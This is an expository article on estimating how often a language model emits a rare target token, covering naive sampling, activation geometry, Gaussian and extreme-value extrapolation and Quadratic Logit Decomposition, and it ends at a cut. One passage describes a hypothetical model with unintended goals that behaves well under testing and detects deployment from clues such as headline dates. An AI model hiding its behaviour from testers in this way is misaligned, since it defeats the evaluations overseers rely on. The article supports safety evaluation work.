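# Estimating the probability that a language model emits a rare target token by sampling its internal activations

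## What is being estimated, and why counting outputs fails

Low-probability estimation means estimating the probability of a model behaviour that is too rare to appear in a random sample of practical size. A language model extends a text one small piece, or token, at a time, and the simplest behaviour of this kind is emitting one particular token, the target token. A model might emit a given token on one random prompt in ten million, so a sample of a few thousand prompts will almost certainly miss it. Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), posed this version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* and compared four estimation methods. Webb and colleagues had studied a similar question for image classifiers in 2019. Parulekar and Liu (2026) added a new method for Wu and Hilton's problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language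 Models with Proper Evaluation*.

Some of these methods can estimate the target token's probability without any prompt that produces it. A researcher runs the model on ordinary prompts, records its internal activations, and calculates the estimate from them. Understanding how this works requires a rough picture of what a model computes between receiving a prompt and emitting a token.

### From prompt to token

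Language models operate on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer adds to every vector the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the output of a feed-forward step, which works on one position at a time. Interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents the architecture in these terms.

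The model predicts the next token from the last position in the prompt. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the last position is the only one with access to the entire prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at that position, which puts its numbers on a standard scale. The result is the final activation. One matrix multiplication, the unembedding, converts it into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In Wu and Hilton's small models, the unembedding converts 512 numbers into 48,262 logits.

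Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose there were only three tokens, with logits 5, 3 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 87.6%, 11.9% and 0.6%. At T = 0.5 the first token already has 98.2%, and as T shrinks towards 0 it takes everything. Argmax decoding, also known as temperature 0, is this limiting case: the model always emits the token with the largest logit, so the same prompt always leads to the same token.

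### The probability in question

Take a model M with argmax decoding, so that M(x) is the token it emits after the prompt x. Take also a target token t and an input distribution D, which is an exact recipe for generating random prompts. The quantity to estimate is

p = Pr[M(x) = t] for a random prompt x from D,

or, in terms of logits,

p = Pr[zₜ(x) > zᵢ(x) for every other token i].

The model is deterministic, so for any given prompt it either outputs the target token or doesn't. The only randomness is in the choice of prompt, and p is the probability that the model outputs the target token on a prompt drawn from D. Computing p exactly is infeasible because a prompt with 30 free positions and a vocabulary of 48,262 has about 10¹⁴⁰ possible versions.

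The probability p that the model emits t therefore depends on the input distribution D as well as on the model. A token that almost never appears after random hexadecimal digits may be common after random Spanish words (Wu and Hilton use both kinds of prompt). The targets in their experiments have probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

Wu and Hilton's general definition covers any yes-or-no property of the output that a program can check, not just the presence of a single token. In their example, a program tests for buggy code by giving the model's output to GPT-4, asking whether the code contains bugs, and checking whether the reply ends in YES. Wu and Hilton concede that the single-token version is unrealistic, since a developer worried about one token could filter it out, and the behaviours people fear involve long stretches of generated text or actions in the outside world. The single-token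 version is easier to study because a researcher can check the event from the logits alone, without a separate judge.

### Two quantities that are easy to confuse with it

For one known prompt, the probability of a given next token can be computed exactly, however small it is. A single run of the model, called a forward pass, produces all the logits, and softmax converts them to probabilities. A token whose logit is 27.6 below the largest, for example, has a probability of at most about 10⁻¹² at temperature 1. The probability of a specific longer output can also be computed this way. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, compute the probability of a particular harmful sentence in one forward pass. Estimating p is harder because nobody knows which prompts to run.

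A different problem arises when the prompt is fixed and the model samples a long answer at random. Very many answers could count as harmful, so there is no single probability to read off. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies this case by putting 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B produced one answer per request by always taking the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer. In Wu and Hilton's problem, only the prompt is random, so drawing 10,000 answers to the same prompt would yield the same token every time.

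Jones and colleagues connect the two by assigning each prompt an elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour. One quantity they forecast is the fraction of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. Under argmax decoding, every elicitation probability is either 0 or 1, so that fraction is exactly p.

### Why anyone wants such numbers

The simplest reason is that developers test a model on thousands of prompts and then deploy it on billions. Angell and colleagues point out that if each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, a million queries a day will produce one such output a day on average. (The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.) If a behaviour must not happen even once, a test that can detect it only at rates of one in a thousand or higher is not much use.

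Wu and Hilton's other reason is that the prompts change. A behavior that occurs on one training prompt in a billion can become frequent in deployment, because users bring different material or because an attacker has searched for prompts that trigger it. You can use an estimate made under the old distribution to check whether the behavior occurs at all, and so could become more common, but not to find its new frequency.

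The most demanding case is deliberate misbehaviour. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, describes a model with goals its developers did not intend, which behaves well whenever the prompt could plausibly come from training. It might recognise deployment from clues such as the dates on newspaper headlines. Ordinary testing would find nothing wrong with it. The proposal is to build an input distribution wide enough to give some probability, however small, to every prompt that could occur in deployment, and then to estimate the probability of catastrophe under that distribution. Wu and Hilton add that catastrophe must be defined strictly enough that the model could not meet the definition by accident, since otherwise a small positive estimate would mean little. I think the larger difficulty in practice is that widening the distribution reduces the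 probability of any particular trigger, so the required estimates could easily fall far below 10⁻⁹.

### The error of counting

The obvious way to estimate p is naive sampling: generate n random prompts, run the model on each, count the hits and divide by n. Each run is a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability p, so its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent flips leaves the mean at p and divides the variance by n. The typical error is the square root of that variance, and dividing it by p gives the relative error:

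√(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np) for small p.

The quantity np is the expected number of hits. A hundred expected hits give a relative error of 10%, and four give 50%. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, solve the formula for n and find that a relative error of δ requires n = 1/(pδ²) runs. They also note an advantage of the method: its accuracy depends only on p and n, regardless of the number of input dimensions or how irregular the set of triggering inputs is. But because p is tiny here, the method needs a very large number of runs.

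Wu and Hilton allow each method about 2¹⁶ = 65,536 runs of the model. For a token with p = 10⁻⁷, the expected number of hits is 65,536 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 0.0066. In more than 99% of attempts, naive sampling gets no hits and returns an estimate of 0. In the remaining attempts it nearly always gets one hit, and the estimate is 1/65,536, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 150 times too high. By the formula, the relative error is about 1,200%. Reducing it to 10% would take a billion runs, or a hundred billion for a token with p = 10⁻⁹.

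At p = 10⁻⁵, the upper end of Wu and Hilton's range, this budget gives naive sampling about a 48% chance of at least one hit, so their statement that it would almost never produce a positive estimate is a little too pessimistic there. One hit is still a poor basis for an estimate. Even the benchmark's reference values, which Wu and Hilton obtained by brute force from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) runs, are imprecise for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu calculate that a token with p = 10⁻⁹ has roughly four expected hits in those runs, and a relative error of about 48%.

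Seeing no hits does give some information about p. If p were 3/n, the chance of no hits in n runs would be about 5%, so 65,536 runs without a hit are decent evidence that p is below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. But they cannot distinguish 10⁻⁷ from 10⁻¹² or, in Wu and Hilton's example, 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. The error therefore has to be measured in relative terms. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁷ as 0 gives an absolute error of only 10⁻⁷, but it implies that a billion runs will produce no hits, when the expected number is a hundred.

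### Averaging probabilities instead of counting tokens

Counting outputs is wasteful if the model samples its tokens at a temperature above 0, because each forward pass already computes the exact probability s(x) of the target token for the prompt x. The overall probability of the target token is the mean of s(x) over random prompts, so one can estimate it by averaging s(x) over a sample of prompts, without sampling any tokens.

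*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows, for ordinary test scores, why averaging probabilities is better than counting outputs. The variance of a count comes from both the variation of s(x) between prompts and the noise from sampling a token for each prompt. Averaging the probabilities removes the sampling noise and leaves Var(s)/n. In Miller's example, where s is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this cuts the variance by two thirds. Averaging never increases the variance, and it requires no additional runs.

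For rare tokens the gain can be enormous or nil, depending on how the probability is spread over the prompts. Suppose a fraction f of prompts give the target token probability c, and all others give it practically none. The overall probability is fc. Counting has a relative error of about 1/√(nfc), while averaging has one of √((1 − f)/(nf)), in which c does not appear. So what matters for averaging is how rare the relevant prompts are. How unlikely the token is on those prompts makes no difference. Here are three ways of arriving at the same overall probability of 10⁻⁷, with 65,536 prompts:

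| How the probability is spread | Relative error of counting | Relative error of averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt gives the token 10⁻⁷ | about 1,200% | 0 |
| One prompt in 1,000 gives it 10⁻⁴ | about 1,200% | about 12% |
| One prompt in 10 million gives it nearly 1 | about 1,200% | about 1,200% |

In the last row, the sample almost certainly contains none of the prompts that matter, so the average reflects only the negligible probabilities on the rest. The sample can't reveal this error, because its values may agree closely with one another and all be irrelevant. Jones and colleagues find that risk often concentrates in the few queries with the largest elicitation probabilities, so this case is realistic.

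Argmax decoding is always the bad case, because it makes every s(x) either 0 or 1, so averaging s(x) is the same as counting outputs. Averaging the temperature-1 probabilities instead doesn't solve this, because it estimates a different quantity from p. In the first two rows of the table, the target token has a temperature-1 probability of at most 10⁻⁴ on any prompt and never has the largest logit, so p under argmax decoding is exactly 0.

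A prompt adds 0 to the count whenever the target token's logit is not the largest, whether it fell short by 0.1 or by 30. The forward pass computes that gap and the final activation it came from. An estimator could use both, but naive sampling discards them.

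## The activations that produce the target token, and a Gaussian estimate of their probability

The final activation determines every logit, and therefore whether the model produces the target token. Wu calls the set of final activations that produce it the acceptance region. The probability p is the chance that a random prompt's final activation falls in this region. The unembedding determines the region exactly, but the distribution of activations is uncertain because researchers have to fit it to a sample of prompts, and for a rare token that sample usually contains no activation in the region. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from ARC, calls this approach activation extrapolation and also uses the term for fits to the logits.

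### The acceptance region

Write v for the final activation and wᵢ for the column of the unembedding that belongs to token i, so that zᵢ = wᵢ·v. The target token t beats token i when

(wₜ − wᵢ)·v > 0.

The vectors that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, which is the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary, here one through the origin. The target's logit has to exceed every other token's, so in Wu and Hilton's models the acceptance region S is the intersection of 48,261 half-spaces. An intersection of half-spaces is convex, so S contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. If the target's logit is higher than token i's at both ends of the segment, it is also higher in between, because the logit difference at a weighted average of two activations is the same weighted average of the two differences. S is also a cone, because multiplying an activation by a positive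 number multiplies every logit by that number and doesn't change which token has the highest logit.

The final normalisation restricts where in this space activations can lie. Layer normalisation takes the last layer's output h, subtracts the average of its components from each of them, and divides by their standard deviation. Apart from a learned adjustment of each component, every result has length √512 ≈ 22.6, so all final activations lie on a sphere. A Gaussian fitted to them also covers points inside and outside the sphere. These differences in length don't affect which token has the highest logit, since that depends only on the direction of v. But the fixed length of real activations means that their components can't vary freely, because if one is unusually large the others have to be smaller.

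Dividing by a positive number can't change the sign of a logit difference either, so the vectors h that lead to the target token also form an intersection of half-spaces. If the model adds a fixed bias to each logit, the region before normalisation is still a cone but may not be convex. Parulekar and Liu fit their distribution to h because their method moves vectors in activation space, and before normalisation those vectors don't have to stay on a sphere.

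S can be empty. If wₜ is a weighted average of other tokens' columns, the target's logit is the same weighted average of their logits, so it can never exceed the largest of them. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, call such tokens unargmaxable. For these tokens, p is exactly 0 under every input distribution. Grivas et al. tested 7 language models and 143 translation models, using linear programming to check whether a doubtful token's half-spaces had a point in common. They found unargmaxable tokens, mostly rare and noisy vocabulary items, in 13 of the translation models and none of the language models. If a model adds biases to its logits, a token's region can be bounded and lie outside the range of activations that the network produces.

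The benchmark avoids this problem because every target token appeared at least a few times in the brute-force runs. For a token that nobody has seen the model emit, the test takes little compute and is worth running first. But passing it is only weak evidence that a prompt from D can produce the token, because S may contain many vectors that no prompt from D leads to.

### Whitening

Ordinary distance in activation space is a poor guide to probability. Parulekar and Liu find that in the benchmark's small models, as in large ones, a few components of h are orders of magnitude larger in scale than the rest. A step of length 1 may be trivial in one direction and unheard of in another. Whitening corrects for this. Let μ be the mean of the sampled activations and Σ their covariance matrix. Choose a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ, and write

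v = Au + μ, so that u = A⁻¹(v − μ).

The whitened vector u has mean 0 and covariance A⁻¹Σ(A⁻¹)ᵀ, which is the identity matrix. Its components are therefore uncorrelated and its variance is 1 in every direction, so lengths are measured in standard deviations. Many matrices A satisfy the condition, but they differ only by a rotation or reflection of u and all give the same lengths. The final normalisation leaves one direction with no variance, so A has no inverse. Wu adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ before computing A, which makes A invertible.

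Half-spaces remain half-spaces in the new coordinates. The target beats token i when

gᵢ·u > cᵢ, where gᵢ = Aᵀ(wₜ − wᵢ) and cᵢ = μ·(wᵢ − wₜ).

The average lead of token i over the target is cᵢ, and the standard deviation of that lead is the length of gᵢ. The boundary lies at a distance cᵢ/‖gᵢ‖ from the origin. For example, if token i leads by 12 on average with a standard deviation of 3, its boundary is 4 units from the origin.

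### The shortest accepting vector

The shortest accepting vector u* is the point of the whitened acceptance region S closest to the origin. If the whitened activations are Gaussian, their density at u is proportional to exp(−‖u‖²/2), which falls as u gets longer, so u* has the highest density of any accepting point. In this sense, it is the most likely activation to have produced the target token. u* is unique because S is convex. If two points in S were tied for closest, their midpoint would also be in S and would be closer to the origin. Wu and Hilton's QLD method uses the direction of u* to split activations into two parts.

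Structural engineers have long used the same construction to estimate the probability that a structure fails. They call the point the design point, or the most likely failure point. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou, 2021) describes the first-order reliability method, which converts the uncertain quantities into independent standard normal variables, finds the failure point closest to the origin, and replaces the true boundary of the failure region with a flat one through that point.

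An engineer starts from a specified distribution of loads and strengths, so the conversion to normal variables is exact, but the failure boundary is usually curved and each test of it may require a long simulation. For a language model, the boundary is known exactly and made of flat pieces, but the distribution of activations is uncertain. Whitening matches only its mean and covariance to those of a standard normal.

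Finding u* means projecting the origin onto an intersection of half-spaces. Hildreth's algorithm, a standard method for this, works as follows:

1. Start at u = 0, and give every competitor i a running total λᵢ = 0.
2. Take a competitor i and compute δ = (cᵢ − gᵢ·u)/‖gᵢ‖². Adding δgᵢ to u would put it exactly on that competitor's boundary.
3. If δ is less than −λᵢ, set it to −λᵢ, so that the total can't become negative.
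4. Add δ to λᵢ and δgᵢ to u. Go on to the next competitor, and keep cycling through all of them until u settles.

The running totals let the algorithm undo earlier steps that went too far. For example, with two dimensions and two competitors, the boundaries might be x = 3 and x + y = 5. From (0, 0), the first step goes to (3, 0) and the next to (4, 1). Both inequalities now hold, so a simpler procedure would stop there, at a distance of 4.12. Hildreth's algorithm instead corrects the overshoot past x = 3 by moving back to (3, 1). It then moves to (3.5, 1.5), (3, 1.5), and so on towards (3, 2), the closest point that satisfies both inequalities, at a distance of 3.61. The algorithm does all this without running the model again.

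Grivas and colleagues use a quicker search to prove that a token can be the argmax, for which any accepting vector is enough. They start at wₜ, find the token with the highest logit there, reflect the vector across the boundary between that token and the target, and repeat. This often finds an accepting vector within a few steps, but that vector isn't necessarily the shortest.

### From a distance to a probability

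Draw the plane through u* at right angles to it. Because S is convex, all of S lies on the far side of that plane. Under a standard Gaussian, the probability of landing beyond a plane at distance β is Φ(−β), the ordinary one-dimensional normal tail. The half-space estimate is therefore

p ≈ Φ(−‖u*‖).

This is the formula of the first-order reliability method. It needs a particular distribution only in its last step. The documentation of OpenTURNS, an open-source library for uncertainty analysis, gives a version for any distribution that looks the same in every direction, with that distribution's own one-dimensional tail in place of Φ. The choice of tail matters a great deal. One alternative is the Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which has a similar bell shape but gives extreme values far more probability:

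| Distance to the acceptance region | Gaussian tail | Student-t tail | Student-t tail, rescaled to variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0021 | 0.00066 |
| 5.5 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0014 | 0.00043 |

The last column is the fairer comparison because whitened components have variance 1, while an unscaled Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom has variance 5/3. Its estimate at distance 5 is still more than 2,000 times the Gaussian one. An error of half a unit in the distance changes the Gaussian estimate by a factor of 15 and the Student-t estimate by a factor of about 1.5.

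The sample is not enough to show which tail is right. With 65,536 prompts, the most extreme value in any fixed direction has a tail probability of roughly 1 in 65,536, which for a Gaussian corresponds to 4.2 standard deviations. Beyond that point there are no data, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape. The indirect evidence is against the Gaussian. Wu reports that activations in these models are highly non-Gaussian, especially for input distributions with few possible values. When Parulekar and Liu tuned their method with a Gaussian in place of a Student-t, the loss was higher by a median factor of 5.12.

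Replacing S with a half-space also introduces error, separate from the error in the tail. If the activations were Gaussian, Φ(−‖u*‖) would be an upper bound on p, since S is only part of the half-space. In the two-dimensional example, the half-space beyond (3, 2) has probability 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, while S, a corner between two boundaries, has probability 6.6 × 10⁻⁵. The overestimate can be much larger with thousands of boundaries in 512 dimensions.

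High dimension also makes u* an unusual point. A standard Gaussian vector with 512 components almost always has a length between 20 and 25. An activation that just crosses a boundary at distance 5 typically also lies about 22 units away in directions perpendicular to u*, so u*, with a length of 5, is much shorter than the activations the model computes. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) accordingly states that, for low-dimensional problems in particular, the region around the design point contributes much of the failure probability. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) gives a similar warning for very high dimensions, crediting earlier work by Katafygiotis and Zuev. The half-space formula uses only the component in the direction of u*, so it doesn't require activations to cluster around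 that point. But it requires the boundary to stay flat across the wide band where activations lie, and other competitors' boundaries may cross it there.

### Gaussian Logit Difference

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), Wu and Hilton's baseline, skips the geometry and works with a single number per prompt, the gap between the target's logit and the largest logit:

Δₜ(x) = zₜ(x) − maxᵢ zᵢ(x).

The gap is 0 when the target has the largest logit and negative otherwise. (Parulekar and Liu leave the target out of the maximum, so their gap is positive when the target has the largest logit. For a rare token, the sampled values are practically the same either way.) GLD computes the mean m and standard deviation σ of the gap over the sampled prompts and treats the gap as Gaussian. The estimate is Pr[N(m, σ²) ≥ 0] = Φ(m/σ). If m = −15 and σ = 3, zero is 5 standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate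 is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

If the target had only one competitor, this would be exactly the half-space estimate, because the distance to the competitor's boundary is the competitor's average lead divided by the lead's standard deviation. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) contrasts the engineering versions of these two estimates. Cornell's reliability index of 1969 is the mean of the safety margin over its standard deviation, and the Hasofer–Lind index of 1974 is the distance to the design point. A weakness of both Cornell's index and GLD is that cubing the gap would change the ratio of its mean to its standard deviation, and so the estimate, even though the same prompts would still produce the target token. The distance to S wouldn't change, because it depends only on S and the whitening.

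In practice Wu and Hilton use a more flexible formula:

estimate = exp(−(a·m/(σ + ε))² + b) + c.

Far from the mean, the Gaussian tail is close to a constant times exp(−(m/σ)²/2), so this formula has roughly the right shape. With a = 0.71, b = −2.5 and ε = c = 0, it comes within a few percent of the true Gaussian tail at 5 standard deviations. A smaller a makes the tail heavier. The constant ε keeps the ratio from becoming too large when σ is tiny, and c can set a minimum for the estimates.

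Wu and Hilton fit all four constants to minimise the loss over all the target tokens of an input distribution. This requires the tokens' true probabilities, so nobody could fit GLD this way to a behaviour whose probability is unknown. GLD in this form is closer to a regression curve than to a Gaussian model. Even when fitted using the true probabilities, it scores barely better than a constant guess.

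The gap isn't Gaussian even when every logit is, because the largest of many Gaussian variables is skewed towards high values. This skew alone can have little effect on GLD's estimate. Suppose the target and 999 competitors have independent standard normal logits. By symmetry, the target has the largest logit with probability 0.001. The largest competing logit averages about 3.24 and varies little, so most of the gap's variation comes from the target's logit, which is Gaussian, and GLD's estimate is 0.0011.

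More serious errors arise when different kinds of prompt have different leading tokens. Suppose that on most prompts the gap is Gaussian with mean −15 and standard deviation 2, but on one prompt in a thousand, perhaps those that end with a particular character, the mean is −6. Nearly all the prompts that produce the target come from this small group, and p is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The group hardly affects the overall mean and standard deviation, so the plain Gaussian formula gives about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, some twenty million times too low. A sample of 65,536 prompts would include about 66 from the group, and their gaps would stand out clearly from the rest, but GLD loses this information by averaging over all the prompts.

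### Fitting only the largest values

Jones and colleagues avoid this by discarding almost the whole sample. They turn each prompt's elicitation probability q into a score

ψ = −log(−log q),

which rises with q. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of prompts that score above ψ (this S has nothing to do with the acceptance region). Their assumption is that for high scores log S(ψ) is a straight line in ψ. They fit the line to the ten highest scores by least squares and extend it to prompts rarer than any in the sample.

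The justification comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest of n random values, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three families as n grows, whatever distribution the values came from. One is the Gumbel family, for which the probability of exceeding x is 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)), with constants μ and β. For large x this is close to e^(−(x − μ)/β), whose logarithm is linear in x. Jones and colleagues give a looser argument for expecting the Gumbel family in particular, based on an analogy with the scaling laws of model training that treats a search through more prompts as a kind of optimisation.

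For example, suppose one prompt in 100 scores above −3 and one in 1,000 above −2.5, corresponding to elicitation probabilities of 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. The line through these points rises by 0.5 for each tenfold drop in frequency, so one prompt in 100,000 should score above −1.5, an elicitation probability of about 1%. A behaviour that looked negligible in the test would then occur fairly readily on the worst prompt of a larger deployment.

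For comparison, Jones and colleagues also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, using their mean and standard deviation just as GLD does with logit gaps. The test closest to estimating p concerned 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question a model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. Here the elicitation probability was the chance that the tested model would supply a key word of the harmful answer, given the words leading up to it. The task was to forecast the fraction of prompts on which this chance exceeded a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, using only evaluation samples in which no prompt had exceeded it. Converted from the average error in the logarithm, the forecasts were off by these factors:

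| Prompts in the evaluation sample | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal distribution fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 2,100 |
| 200 | 6.6 | 2,900 |
| 500 | 6.0 | 6,300 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 11,000 |

The normal fit gets worse with more data. Extra prompts give more precise estimates of the mean and standard deviation, but these describe the bulk of the distribution and predict this tail poorly. Averaging the forecasts from many random samples cut the error of the ten-score line from a factor of about 6 to about 2.4, but barely changed the error of the normal fit. Much of the line's error is therefore noise from having only ten points, whereas the normal fit is consistently wrong in the same direction.

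The two methods were closer on an easier task, in which Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude for the line and 2.4 for the normal fit. The line underestimated the probability 34% of the time and the normal fit 72% of the time, an important difference if the forecast is meant to warn of danger. These tests extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude, always to new prompts from the same distribution as the sample.

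Under argmax decoding every elicitation probability is 0 or 1, which leaves no scores to extrapolate. One could extrapolate the logit gap instead, by fitting a line to the logarithm of the survival fraction for the ten largest gaps and extending it to a gap of 0. In the example with two kinds of prompt, a line through the gaps expected at ranks 1 and 10 gives about 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, roughly twice the true value. If the gap is Gaussian, the line is slightly worse than GLD, because the logarithm of a Gaussian tail bends downwards. For an event 5 standard deviations from the mean, this curvature makes the line's estimate too high by a factor of about 1.8.

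Neither fit can account for a kind of prompt that is missing from the sample. If the prompts with a mean gap of −6 were one in ten million instead of one in a thousand, the ten largest gaps would almost certainly all come from ordinary prompts, and the line would describe the tail of those prompts instead of the rare ones.

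## Recombining activation components: Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) constructs activations more extreme than any in the sample by combining one component of one prompt's activation with the rest of another's, so it doesn't need a formula for the tail. With 65,536 prompts there are about 4.3 billion such combinations, and QLD estimates p as the fraction of them that lie in the acceptance region.

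The method grew out of an earlier attempt to model the logits as Gaussian, which Hilton describes in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work. The Gaussian fit missed the tails, but it let the researchers split the logits into two independent parts, so they kept the split and dropped the Gaussian assumption. Hilton compares the method to imagining a blue triangle and a red circle after seeing a red triangle and a blue circle. It applies the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as independent by default until there is a reason not to.

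### The algorithm

For a target token t and an input distribution D, QLD works as follows:

1. Draw n prompts from D, run the model on each, and record the final activations. Wu and Hilton spend their whole budget on this step, so n = 65,536.
2. Whiten the activations, which gives vectors u₁, …, uₙ.
3. Choose a direction d, a vector of length 1. QLD uses the direction of the shortest accepting vector u*.
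4. Split each uᵢ into a number aᵢ = d·uᵢ, which measures how far it extends along d, and a remainder bᵢ = uᵢ − aᵢd, which is perpendicular to d.
5. Pair every number with every remainder to form n² synthetic activations aᵢd + bⱼ.
6. Report the share of them that lie in the whitened acceptance region S:

estimate = (number of pairs (i, j) with aᵢd + bⱼ in S) / n².

The n pairs with i = j are the original activations, and all the others are new combinations. The smallest positive estimate QLD can return is 1/n², or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for this budget, compared with 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for naive sampling.

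Step 4 relies on the whitening, which makes a and b uncorrelated. In the original coordinates they would generally be correlated, and recombining them would destroy that correlation. Uncorrelated parts can still be dependent, and any remaining dependence biases the estimate.

Because the unembedding is linear, splitting an activation splits every logit into two terms, one from each part, hence the method's name. Hilton notes that one could equally well split the logits themselves. Splitting the final activation takes less computation because it has 512 numbers instead of 48,262.

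QLD uses the input distribution only to sample prompts, so ARC expects it could work unchanged on prompts whose tokens depend on one another, such as text written by another model.

### An example with four points

Suppose the sample consists of four activations with two components each: (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). Their mean is 0 and their components are uncorrelated. Each component has variance 2, so full whitening would also divide everything by √2, but this rescaling doesn't affect the example. Suppose the model emits the target token when the two components sum to at least 4.

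The sums for the four points are 2, −2, 2 and −2, so direct counting gives 0 out of 4. If d points along the horizontal axis, the values of a are 2, −2, 0 and 0, and the vertical remainders are 0, 0, 2 and −2. Of the 16 pairs, only the one with a = 2 and remainder 2 reaches a sum of 4, so the estimate is 1/16.

The accepted point (2, 2) is further from the origin than any of the four observed points, although both of its components occurred in the sample. QLD can go beyond its data only by recombining observed components like this. The values of a that it uses never exceed the largest one observed, and any kind of prompt missing from the sample is also missing from the pairs.

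### One interval for each remainder

Because S is convex, QLD doesn't need to check all 4.3 billion pairs against 48,261 competing tokens, which would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ comparisons. For a fixed remainder bⱼ, the points ad + bⱼ form a straight line as a varies, and a straight line meets a convex set in a single interval, which may be empty or extend to infinity. So for each bⱼ, QLD finds the ends of this interval, ℓⱼ and rⱼ, and counts how many of a₁, …, aₙ fall between them.

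The ends follow from the logits of prompt j. Let gₖ·d be the rate at which the target's lead over a competitor k grows as the activation moves along d. On prompt j, the activation starts at aⱼ, where competitor k leads by zₖ(xⱼ) − zₜ(xⱼ). After a move to a, the target is ahead of k if

(a − aⱼ)(gₖ·d) > zₖ(xⱼ) − zₜ(xⱼ).

If gₖ·d is positive, this sets a lower limit for a, and if it is negative, an upper limit. If it is zero, changing a has no effect, so the target beats k either everywhere on the line or nowhere. The interval runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit.

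In the four-point example, the remainder 2 requires a ≥ 2, the two remainders of 0 each require a ≥ 4, and the remainder −2 requires a ≥ 6. One sampled a meets the first condition and none meets the others, which again gives 1 out of 16.

To count quickly, QLD sorts the aᵢ once and then locates each end of each interval in the sorted list by binary search. Each search halves the list at every step, so it takes about 16 steps for 65,536 numbers, and all the searches together take about two million. Computing the intervals takes more work, because 65,536 remainders and 48,261 competitors give about 3.2 billion limits, but this is still 65,536 times less work than testing each pair separately. Wu and Hilton describe the computation as proportional to n, apart from logarithmic factors, and expect running the model to account for most of it.

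The same sample of activations can be used for every target token. The activations and the whitening don't depend on t, so a new target requires recomputing only the direction, the split and the intervals, without running the model again. Wu and Hilton use the same 65,536 activations for all 256 targets of an input distribution, or 256 runs per target. Their methods that search for prompts need a separate set of runs for each token. A disadvantage of sharing activations is that an unusual sample can distort many estimates at once, so the errors for different targets aren't independent.

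### How many samples recombination saves

The number of samples QLD saves depends on how evenly a and b influence whether the model outputs the target token. Wu illustrates this with a and b as independent standard normal variables and three events: a > 10, a + b > 10√2, and a + 2b > 10√5. All three have the same probability, but QLD needs very different numbers of samples to detect them.

In the general case, the event is

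αa + √(1 − α²) b > β,

where α is the weight of a, between 0 and 1. The left side is a standard normal variable for every α, so p = Φ(−β), which is roughly exp(−β²/2). This approximation leaves out a factor that changes slowly with β. Solving for the threshold gives β ≈ √(2 ln(1/p)).

By a similar approximation, the largest of n standard normal values is about √(2 ln n). QLD pairs every a with every b, so the largest a meets the largest b, and together they reach

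(α + √(1 − α²)) √(2 ln n).

The first accepted pairs appear when this equals β. Solving for n gives Wu's general formula:

n ≈ p^(−1/(α + √(1 − α²))²).

If a has all the influence, α is 1 and n ≈ p⁻¹, as with naive sampling. If a and the other part have equal influence, α = 1/√2, the bracket squared is 2, and n ≈ p^(−1/2). Each part then needs to reach only β/√2, which has probability about √p, and the pairing combines parts that reach it. For weights in the ratio 1 to 2, α = 1/√5, the bracket squared is 9/5, and n ≈ p^(−5/9).

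| Weights of the two parts | Samples for a first hit | At p = 10⁻⁷ | At p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | p⁻¹ | 10 million | 1 billion |
| 1 and 2 | p^(−5/9) | 7,700 | 100,000 |
| 1 and 1 | p^(−1/2) | 3,200 | 32,000 |

Wu and Hilton chose their budget with this quadratic gain in mind, since the square of 65,536 exceeds 10⁹. The table shows that the margin is small, because at p = 10⁻⁹ weights of 1 and 2 are enough to push the requirement above the budget.

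### Why the pairs are not independent samples

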